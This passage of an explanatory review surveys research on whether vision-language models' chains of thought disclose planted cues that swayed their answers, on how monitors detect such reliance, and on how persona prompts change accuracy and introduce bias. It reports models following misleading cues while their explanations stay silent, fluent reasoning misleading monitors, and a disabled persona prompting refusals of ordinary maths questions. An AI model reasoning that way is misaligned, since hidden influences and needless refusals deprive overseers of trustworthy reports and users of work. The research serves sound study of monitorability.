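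A description can be true and still leave out something that influenced the model's answer. Researchers test for such influences by planting cues in the input. The written steps may also matter less as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models.

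## Planted cues: does the explanation name what swayed the answer?

A researcher plants a cue in a question by adding something that points to one answer but leaves the evidence unchanged. For a photo of a surfer, the researcher might add "I think the answer is swimming" to the prompt, then ask the model the question with and without this sentence. If the answer reliably changes from "surfing" to "swimming" when the sentence is present, the cue caused the change, and the model's explanation should mention the cue.

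The design comes from work on language models by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and that their reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

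### Cues in the text and in the image

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the test to 12 VLMs. It used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. Each text cue had a rough counterpart in the image.

| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
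| Suggestion | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A suggestion written on the photo |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

Every question had one version in which the cue favoured the correct answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures the cue's influence. To exclude chance differences, Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test:

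χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b),

where a is the number of questions that the model answered correctly only with the helpful cue, and b is the number it answered correctly only with the misleading one. If a is 12 and b is 3, χ² is 81 / 15 = 5.4, which exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84. If a is 8 and b is 7, it is only 0.07.

When an answer changed with the cue, GPT-4.1 classified the chain of thought by whether it gave the cue as a reason, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason gave the cue as a reason much more often than the other models, which effectively never did, however strongly the cue affected them. But even the reasoning models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned box thickness or left-right arrangement.

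Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally in photos. In the Waterbirds dataset, the model decides whether a bird is a water or land bird, and the background can mislead it. In CelebA, it decides whether a celebrity is blond, and gender can mislead it because more of the women are blond. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| | Waterbirds accuracy, background helps / misleads | Chains that gave the background as a reason | CelebA accuracy, gender helps / misleads | Chains that gave gender as a reason |
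|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% / 49% | 41% | 94% / 88% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% / 64% | 76% | 91% / 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% / 36% | 94% | 94% / 87% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% / 62% | 88% | 93% / 85% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 96% / 85% | 87% | 93% / 86% | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the rate ranged from 41% to 94% for the background and never exceeded 1% for gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Habitat is real evidence about a bird, but gender is a poor reason to call someone blond when the hair is visible.

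The CelebA result is weaker evidence of omission than it appears. Gender changed accuracy by at most 10 points, and the helpful and misleading versions are photos of different people, so blond men may be harder to classify for other reasons. If gender didn't affect most of these answers, leaving it out of their explanations was correct. The planted cues are better evidence because the photo and question stay almost the same. The Waterbirds results do show that explanations from models such as LLaVA-CoT can mention something that influenced the answer, even though they almost never mentioned the planted cues.

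Another sign of influence was that, in some chains, the model reasoned towards the correct answer and then switched to the one the cue pointed to. In one example, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning and suggest that it could serve as a warning when a chain doesn't mention the cue. It was less common with image cues, which models also mentioned least.

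### More acknowledgment, more errors

A model can follow a misleading cue even when its explanation mentions it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both whether the answer followed the cue and whether the explanation mentioned it, on the same questions. They asked four open VLMs with 4 to 9 billion parameters about the colours of polygons in synthetic scenes and of recoloured objects in COCO photos. An image cue marked one option in the picture, and a text cue endorsed an option in words. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple without a cue. When either cue pointed to red, it answered "red" and did not mention the cue in its explanation.

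Their two main measures are the following.

- The targeted-error rate is the share of scenes in which the model chooses the wrong option that the cue endorses.
- The silent-failure rate is the share of scenes in which it does so and the explanation mentions no cue.

Acknowledgment connects the two:

silent-failure rate = targeted-error rate × (1 − share of targeted errors with acknowledgment).

The silent-failure rate can therefore fall either because the model follows the cue less often or because its explanations mention the cue more often when it does follow it.

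The main comparison used 50 polygon scenes that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly without cues. In one condition, the image contained a misleading mark. In the other, the prompt also contained a sentence endorsing the same wrong option.

| | Targeted errors | With acknowledgment | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image mark only | 44 of 50 (88%) | 4 | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Image mark and text | 49 of 50 (98%) | 43 | 6 of 50 (12%) |

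Putting these figures into the formula gives

image mark only: 0.88 × (1 − 4/44) = 0.80

image mark and text: 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12.

The model followed the misleading cues in five more scenes than before, but someone who tracked only silent failures would see them fall from 80% to 12% and might conclude that the model had become more robust.

Most of the new acknowledgments concerned only the text. Of the 49 explanations for targeted errors, 35 named only the text cue, three named only the image mark, five named both and six named neither. A single score for "mentions a cue" would count the 35 as acknowledgments, even though they left out the mark, which on its own had misled the model in most scenes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test whether the model could identify the marks, so it may have failed to recognise them as marks, or recognised them and not mentioned them.

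The other models and the COCO photos gave mixed results. Each pair of numbers shows the count with the image mark alone, then with both cues.

| | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| COCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
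| COCO, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| COCO, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| COCO, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

On polygons, Gemma3 was the only model whose silent failures rose. On COCO, targeted errors and silent failures rose for all four models. Three of them acknowledged a cue more often overall, but not by enough to offset the increase in errors.

The samples are small, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose their main comparison retrospectively. When they widened the confidence intervals to allow for all 24 comparisons, the rise from 44 to 49 errors was no longer distinguishable from no change. Their argument holds even if the rise was due to chance, because silence about the cue fell sharply and resistance to it did not improve. Adding the text also made the endorsement stronger, repeated it and gave the model something easier to put into words, so the comparison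 cannot show that acknowledgment itself causes errors.

A different text cue supports the same conclusion. When the suggestion came from an earlier annotator who "may be incorrect", Qwen2.5-VL made 43 targeted errors in 49 scenes, the same number as with the ordinary suggestion, but its silent failures fell from 39 to 5.

### Asking the model to disclose cues

To remedy this, Rahimiakbar and colleagues instructed the models to describe the visual evidence first and to acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes with both misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures fell from six to zero. It still made 39 targeted errors, though it acknowledged the misleading cues at least in part each time.

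On COCO, the same request raised targeted errors from 54 to 62 and silent failures from 46 or 47 to 60, out of 65 scenes. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, targeted errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Silent failures rose in five and fell in four. Because the request asked for both evidence and acknowledgment, these results do not show the separate effect of each.

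Small versions of current commercial models also varied by task. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them, but it didn't follow them in any of 48 COCO scenes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged them every time. These runs used different procedures, so the results can't be used to rank the models, but they show that a current commercial model, like older and open ones, can follow cues without mentioning them.

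### Can an unmentioned cue act through the reasoning?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning may have helped produce an answer even if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. Suppose the suggestion "swimming" leads a model to look for signs of swimming. It writes that the man's arms are in the water and then answers "swimming". The sentence about his arms may have led to the answer, even though the suggestion prompted it.

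Zaman and Srivastava tested this on language models, using only chains that did not mention the cue. They separated two routes by which the cue could raise the probability p of the endorsed answer. If c is the chain the model writes without the cue and c_h is the chain it writes with it, then

direct effect = p(cue, c) − p(no cue, c)

indirect effect = p(no cue, c_h) − p(no cue, c).

Measuring the indirect effect means removing the cue from the prompt but keeping the chain written under its influence, so any increase in the answer's probability must come from the words of the chain. Suppose the probability of "swimming" is 0.10 with neither the cue nor its chain, 0.30 with only the cue and 0.45 with only its chain. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35.

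When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, though it was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. When the cue was an answer hidden in metadata, the indirect effect was reversed in a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, whose chains of thought made the endorsed answer less likely.

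Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the cue if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of responses that switched to the endorsed answer, m is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's opinion, this probability approached 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models, and for all three it barely rose with k when the cue was less conspicuous.

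Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. A user who reads one response would still see no mention of the cue 87% of the time. The model that judged whether chains mentioned the cue was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only chains that contained none of the cue's words, and reached the same conclusions.

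Zaman and Srivastava were answering an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. In their 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they require a faithful explanation to disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation. By this standard, a chain can help produce an answer and still be unfaithful because it omits the cue. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an explanation has to include. In the swimming example, the reader learns about a step that led to the answer but not that the answer would have been different without the suggestion. Someone using the explanation to predict the model's behaviour needs the second fact more.

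### Evidence from vision-language models

Experiments on VLMs show that text in the reasoning chain can strongly affect the answer, which makes Zaman and Srivastava's mechanism plausible. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edited one clinical detail in the reasoning of two medical VLMs, such as changing the left lung to the right, and checked whether the answer changed to the one the edited reasoning implied.

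| | Edit placed in the model's own reasoning | Edit presented as outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 73.5% | 33.3% |
| MedGemma | 61.6% | 55.9% |

The same sentence influenced LLaVA-Med much more when the model continued from it than when the prompt labelled it as evidence. A test that uses only the labelled format could wrongly suggest that the model mostly ignores its reasoning.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) started the reasoning of ten open VLMs with one false statement about the image. On natural-scene questions that the models could otherwise answer, accuracy was 50%, compared with 94% when the inserted statement had no content. The models still attended to the image but almost never questioned the statement. If a cue leads a model to write a false description early, that description may therefore decide the answer without any further mention of the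 cue.

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the text, so the results show what effect a chain of reasoning can have on the answer, but not what effect it had in a particular case where the explanation left out the cue. A chain may also affect the answer through something other than its reasoning. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 COCO scenes with misleading cues and gave Qwen2.5-VL different texts to continue from.

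| Text the model continued from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the run without cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only its answer from the run without cues | 38 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the run without cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The answer alone worked better than the full reasoning, and the reasoning without the answer hardly worked at all. That remaining reasoning was mostly generic, so more specific observations might have helped. Even so, when a chain states the endorsed answer before the model gives it, that statement could also account for part of Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effect.

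Other studies of chains of thought complicate both positions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with usually reliable cues made a model follow wrong cues much more often, though it still rarely mentioned them. It also changed the cue separately in the prompt and in the chain to distinguish mere mention from real influence. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) accepts that unmentioned cues can act through the chain, but reports that metrics for detecting unfaithful chains fail on wrong answers, where users most need a warning.

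### Monitoring reliance on text and image

A researcher who plants a cue knows what to look for, but someone monitoring a model in ordinary use usually does not. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They used mathematics problems that appeared entirely inside an image, so the misleading cue was the only text relevant to the answer. If the cue changed the answer, the model had relied on text when it should have relied on the image.

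The model answered each problem ten times with the cue and ten times without it, and only problems it usually solved without the cue were kept. If a model chose the endorsed option in one of ten runs without the cue and six of ten with it, the cue's effect was 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, then monitored the chains of thought. In one task, it was told that there might be a cue and judged whether the cue had influenced the model. In the other, it was not told this and judged whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

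Which task was easier for the monitor depended on the model under study. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no special training in reasoning, rarely mentioned the cue, so looking for mentions was not very effective. But its short chains often contradicted the image, and the monitor could use these contradictions to recognise reliance on text. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models mentioned the cue more often, which helped when the monitor was looking for it. Without the warning, the monitor often mistook their long, coherent chains for real visual reasoning. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tried GPT-5.4-mini as the monitor on two of the models, it did about as well as the original, so a weak monitor probably doesn't fully explain these results.

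This qualifies the finding that reasoning models mention cues more often. That helps a reader who already suspects a particular influence, but the models' fluent reasoning can keep other readers from noticing it.

Most cues had about the same effect, and were about as easy for the monitor to detect, whether they were written in the image or in the prompt. One subtle cue, a debugging message that implied which answer would earn a reward, influenced the models more when it appeared in the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues had found that models mention cues less often when they are in the image, including written suggestions. The two studies used different models and measures, and most of the image cues that models failed to mention in the earlier study were marks and positions rather than sentences.

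### Acknowledgment, resistance and faithfulness

In the polygon scenes with both misleading cues present, all 48 of Qwen3.5's explanations mentioned a cue. The model followed the cues in 24 scenes and resisted them in the other 24, so a mention did not help predict the answer. In most of the conditions that Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested, models resisted the cues less when their explanations mentioned one, but this pattern depended on which models were included. They also counted a mention as acknowledgment even when the explanation rejected the cue.

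Mentioning a cue also does not establish that it influenced the answer. A model may mention a suggestion because it is in the prompt, or because the instructions ask for it, and still answer from the image. Ding and colleagues edited photos to test the visual concepts that explanations cited, and some of those concepts failed. An explanation that mentions a cue is faithful only if the cue had the role the explanation gives it, and testing that requires comparing the model's answers with and without the cue. Even then, Barez and colleagues point out, mentioning one planted cue does not show that the explanation's other steps mattered or that it includes every other influence.

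A model can also resist misleading text while its explanation gets worse. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with reinforcement learning. They either added a misleading caption to the question or made the model continue from an incorrect opening to its reasoning. A judge model then checked whether the conclusion of the chain of thought matched the final answer. Zhao and colleagues call this match "faithfulness", but state that it measures only consistency, not whether the chain produced the answer.

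Both kinds of misleading text lowered accuracy. After a false start, many of the remaining correct answers contradicted the model's reasoning, which had continued towards the wrong option. The models that best withstood the misleading text also gave answers that contradicted their reasoning most often, even on ordinary questions. Their accuracy apparently depended partly on not following what they had written.

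Zhao and colleagues then tracked a model during reinforcement learning and found that its accuracy rose, but its answers matched its reasoning less often. Training on examples with both true and false captions made the model more resistant to false captions but did not stop this decline. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning was consistent with them restored consistency. But when this reward was combined with the captioned examples, the model tended to learn a shortcut: it followed helpful captions and helpful starts to its reasoning without learning to tell them from false ones.

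Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more accurate under misleading text, and their answers matched their reasoning more often. They frequently noticed that a caption conflicted with the image, but were sometimes misled anyway. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the photo fit the caption.

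## In-context impersonation: what changes when a language model plays a role

Researchers study persona prompts the same way they study planted cues, by changing a few words and comparing the outputs. In a persona prompt, they only tell the model which person to be, without suggesting an answer as a planted cue does. In 2023, Salewski and colleagues compared personas using a gambling game, exam questions, and descriptions of birds and cars. Their personas were people aged 2, 4, 7, 13 and 20, experts in various subjects, a man and a woman, and a black person and a white person.

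Salewski and colleagues prompted Vicuna-13B, an open model, with six phrasings, which were "If you were a {persona}" and five variants written by a language model, such as "Imagine you are a {persona}". They used their second model, the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, only for the exam questions and the descriptions, because the game required too many queries.

### A gambling game at different ages

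The game is a two-armed bandit, in which the player chooses between two arms ten times. At the start of each game, a program randomly draws an average reward for each arm, and every pull gives that average plus some noise. The prompt lists the earlier choices and rewards, and the model answers "1" or "2". A good player balances exploitation (choosing the arm that seems best) against exploration (trying an arm to learn more about it).

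To tell the two apart, Salewski and colleagues calculated what an ideal observer would believe about each arm after every pull: an estimate μ of its average payout and an uncertainty σ. They then fitted this model to the choices:

P(choose arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU).

V = μ₁ − μ₂ is the estimated advantage of arm 1, and RU = σ₁ − σ₂ is how much more uncertain its payout is. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. A high w₁ means the player exploits, while a high w₂ means directed exploration, where the player chooses an arm because less is known about it.

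Suppose the estimates are 2 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2, with uncertainties of 0.5 and 1.5. Then V is 1 and RU is −1. A player with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2 chooses arm 1 with probability Φ(0.3), or 62%. If w₂ is 0.8 instead, the probability is Φ(−0.3), or 38%, so the player usually chooses arm 2, the less familiar arm, despite its lower estimate.

Vicuna played 2,000 games for each age and phrasing. As the persona's age increased from 2 to 20, Vicuna's reward rose (β = 0.17, where β is the slope of a regression on age), its exploitation rose (β = 0.04) and its exploration fell (β = −0.03). From 20 to 60, age had no significant effect on reward. The larger Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with a slope of 0.26 for reward up to age 20.

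Salewski and colleagues note that psychologists have found more directed exploration in children than in adults. The slopes for exploration and exploitation are statistically reliable but small, and the study compares them with published findings, not with data from children playing this game. Vicuna may have reproduced how people write about toddlers and adults. It output only a single digit, so there is no reasoning to examine.

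### Experts and exam questions

The exam questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each. The prompt gave the question and asked, "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" Salewski and colleagues compared four kinds of persona:

- The task expert specialises in the subject of the exam, for example a "high school computer science expert".
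- Domain experts specialise in other subjects from the same field, in this case science and technology.
- Non-domain experts specialise in subjects from other fields, such as law.
- Neutral personas are "student", "average student", "person" and "average person".

Both models were more accurate when impersonating task experts than domain experts, and more accurate as domain experts than as non-domain experts. Vicuna showed this order in all four fields of the benchmark. The exceptions were mainly individual subjects where Vicuna did little better than guessing, such as formal logic and college chemistry.

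The task expert's title also names the subject of the exam, which might improve accuracy even without role-play. When Salewski and colleagues used MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject for every persona, accuracy rose but the experts ranked in the same order. Naming the subject therefore does not explain the whole difference between them.

The neutral personas help to show whether playing the right expert raises accuracy or playing the wrong one lowers it. With ChatGPT, they scored about as well as domain experts and better than non-domain experts. At least part of the gap between the two kinds of expert therefore arose because ChatGPT became less accurate when it played an expert in the wrong field.

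*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2023 paper by Salewski and colleagues among studies without a no-persona control. This is strictly correct, since "person" is still a persona, but the difference may not matter much for this version of ChatGPT. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT-3.5 did about equally well as a "Human" and with no persona. The criticism is stronger for the game and the descriptions, where Salewski and colleagues had no neutral persona and could only compare one role with another.

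### Describing birds and cars

The third experiment combined a language model with CLIP, which matches images to text. It used photos of 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car.

1. The language model answered the question "What is a/an {class name}?" in 45 words, once for every class, in the role of a given persona.
2. Software removed the class name from each description, since CLIP could otherwise have matched the photo to the name.
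3. CLIP compared each photo with all the descriptions and picked the class with the closest one.

The model that took on a persona never received a photo, and CLIP was not given a persona. The experiment therefore measures what the model writes under a persona and how useful that text is to CLIP. It does not test whether a persona changes how a model processes an image.

The persona's age had a large effect. With ChatGPT's descriptions, CLIP identified about 4% of the cars when the persona was 2 years old and 54.9% when it was 20. Random guessing would identify 0.5%. As a 2-year-old, ChatGPT described a Hummer from the year 2000 as "a big car that goes vroom vroom", which fits many cars. As a 20-year-old, it called the same car "a large, military-style SUV designed for off-road use". Readability formulas put the car descriptions at about a third-grade level for the youngest persona and a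 tenth-grade level for the oldest.

The role's expertise also affected the results. When ChatGPT wrote as an ornithologist, CLIP identified about twice as many birds as when it wrote as a car mechanic, and the reverse was true for cars. Because CLIP's own weaknesses and biases also affect the scores, Salewski and colleagues repeated the comparison with three versions of CLIP. The expert role scored higher with each.

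A description can score well without describing the car's appearance better. Older personas named manufacturers more often, and CLIP, which learned from captions on the internet, may well associate a maker's name with its cars. As a 13-year-old, ChatGPT wrote that the Hummer "was made by AM General in the year 2000", which repeats most of the class name, "AM General Hummer SUV 2000". A program that removes only the full class name would probably leave most of those words in place. Vicuna often gave a colour, which cannot distinguish one kind of car from another, and as a 20-year-old it wrongly attributed the Hummer to American Motors.

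### Race and gender

Salewski and colleagues also compared the descriptions by race and gender. The table shows which persona's descriptions led to higher accuracy.

| | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Race, Vicuna | White | Black |
| Race, ChatGPT | White | White |
| Gender, Vicuna | Woman | Man, slightly |
| Gender, ChatGPT | Man | Man |

The persona's race affects car descriptions in opposite directions in the two models. The paper's abstract highlights that a man persona describes cars better than a woman persona, but in Vicuna this difference was small, and the woman persona's advantage on birds was clearer. Vicuna described birds best as a white woman, ahead of both a black woman and a white man.

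In the Vicuna results, every difference by race, gender and expertise was statistically significant. The tests pooled three versions of CLIP, five runs and six phrasings, so even a very small difference could be significant.

Salewski and colleagues suggest that stereotypes in the training data may be responsible. That could explain why descriptions written in the persona of a man worked better for cars. But in a further test with photos of aircraft, the woman persona's descriptions worked better, the opposite of what a stereotype about men and machines would predict. It is safer to conclude that race and gender words changed how useful the descriptions were, and that the direction of the effect depended on the model and the subject.

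### Do expert personas raise accuracy?

Many users begin their prompts with "You are an expert in…" hoping for better answers. The 2023 experiments showed that a model does better when told to play an expert in the relevant field than an expert in another field. Later studies tested whether playing the relevant expert also works better than playing no expert.

Giving a language model a persona changes its answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. On all five question sets, answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases. But the paraphrases resembled one another much more than the personas did, so some of the extra variation may come from more varied wording.

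Giving a language model a role often does not make its answers more accurate. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, from "lawyer" to "mother", on 2,410 factual questions from MMLU. No role did significantly better than a prompt containing only the question, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question had a small advantage over other roles. Always choosing the best role for each question would raise accuracy considerably, though with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, one will often be right by luck. Automatic methods for choosing the role often did no better than picking at random.

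Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks with a no-persona control. They defined two measures:

expertise advantage = accuracy with the expert persona − accuracy with no persona

robustness = the lowest such difference among a group of irrelevant personas.

The irrelevant personas had only a name, such as "Your name is Gustavo", or a favourite colour. Depending on the model and type of expert, the expertise advantage was positive or not significant in 78% to 100% of tasks. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with an expert in each question's speciality, such as ancient history, where accuracy rose significantly in 37% of tasks and never fell significantly. With very narrow specialities, however, Gemma-2-27B got worse in 22% of tasks and better in half as many.

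The irrelevant details lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, more than one would expect. Because the robustness measure uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours, some drops would appear by chance even if the details had no effect. But a separate regression across all the models and tasks found that names and colours lowered accuracy on average.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested whether expert personas did better the more closely their field matched the question, as in the 2023 experiment. They did, but moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, added only 0.2 percentage points on average.

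In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. With no persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one gives a lower total. When given the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3.

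The same study found gains on other tasks. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Expert personas also raised the scores a judge model gave for extracting information and answering science questions, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better format and tone. They suggest that a persona makes the model focus more on following instructions and less on recalling facts, but they did not test this. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, almost any persona helped with reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert was no better than a random one, so the extra text may have mattered more than the role.

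An overall score can hide such changes. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
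| Specialist selected for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The specialist's answers seemed deeper but less clear, and the average score hardly changed. The specialist role scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). The specialist answers were also longer and used more technical terms, so the judge's scores for depth may partly reflect their style.

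In these studies, playing the right expert reliably changes how a model's answers sound, but it produces more correct answers only for some models and tasks. Playing the wrong expert can make answers worse. This is a narrower claim than many readers took from the 2023 results. Most of the models tested are small or have since been superseded, so these effects may differ in the strongest current models.

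### Bias in persona-assigned models

Gupta and colleagues looked for unwanted effects of personas on reasoning. They gave four models 19 personas that differed in race, gender, religion, disability or political affiliation, and tested them on 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. None of these differences is a good reason for a model to score lower.

Of the personas given to ChatGPT-3.5, "a physically-disabled person" had the largest effect. The model's accuracy was on average 33% lower, in relative terms, with this persona than with "an able-bodied person", and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. On college chemistry, the model scored 69% lower as a "Religious person" than as a "Human". The personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person showed no significant overall drop. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models, but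 42% of the personas lowered its accuracy on at least one dataset.

When asked directly who is better at mathematics, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that disability makes no difference. But when told to answer a mathematics question as a physically disabled person, it often wrote that it could not because of the disability. Its general statements about disability did not predict this behaviour.

Such refusals made up 58% of this persona's errors. Their claims about disabled people are false, but they are faithful in the limited sense that they mention the persona, which did change the output, since the same model could answer the question in another role. Many of the remaining errors were ordinary reasoning mistakes that did not mention the persona. They resemble failures in cue experiments where the explanation omits the cue that led to the wrong answer. Telling the model not to make stereotypical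 assumptions had little or no effect.

The wording of the prompts complicates the result. One of the three instructions was "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona," and the other two also told the model to stay true to the identity. A model given such an instruction might treat lower ability as part of the task, in which case the stereotype lies in which identities it treats as less able.

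*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) used a simpler prompt, which began "From now on, you are a [ROLE]", and tested models as agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Scores for typing system commands and querying databases usually changed by no more than 2 to 5 points, but scores in a strategic card game changed much more.

| Card game score | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
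|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The data only partly support Cao and colleagues' claim that stereotypes cause these changes. Of the 18 scores with a persona, 17 are below the same model's score without one, including those for white, European and American personas. The no-persona runs also left out the short opening exchange that assigned the role, so the exchange itself may have disrupted play. Testing a neutral role in the same format would have separated the effect of the exchange from that of stereotypes. The differences between personas are harder to explain by the exchange, but they follow no common pattern across models. The white persona did best of the six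 in DeepSeek-V3 and worst in Qwen3.

Persona bias may not show up in a model's accuracy. *From Single to Societal* (2025) gave personas to models that discussed questions with one another. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions differed by only 2.2 points between gender personas when the model worked alone, but a score for how much other agents trusted the persona differed by 10.8 points.

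Personas can also fail to represent the people they are meant to simulate. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons models gave for socially sensitive judgements, such as whether a text was hateful, with the words that people from different demographic groups had marked as their reasons. The simulated personas mostly agreed with one another and did not match the corresponding groups. An explanation written in persona is therefore poor evidence of how a member of that group would reason.

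In a related kind of test, the model invents the people. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, had 12 models generate 10,000 profiles each and measured how strongly attributes such as gender and occupation went together. Their measure was Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a complete one:

V = √(χ² / (n × m)),

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from what independence would give, n is the number of profiles and m is one less than the smaller number of categories. Suppose a model invents 50 men, of whom 40 are engineers and 10 are nurses, and 50 women with the numbers reversed. Then χ² is 36, m is 1 and V = √(36/100) = 0.6. Larger and newer models did not consistently show weaker associations, and some that had faded returned in later releases.

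### Effects that do not carry over

The opposite results for Vicuna and ChatGPT are less surprising in light of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*. They asked models to choose between two answers, A and B, and changed one attribute of the persona at a time. The effect of the attribute is

d = log(p_A / p_B) with one value − log(p_A / p_B) with the other.

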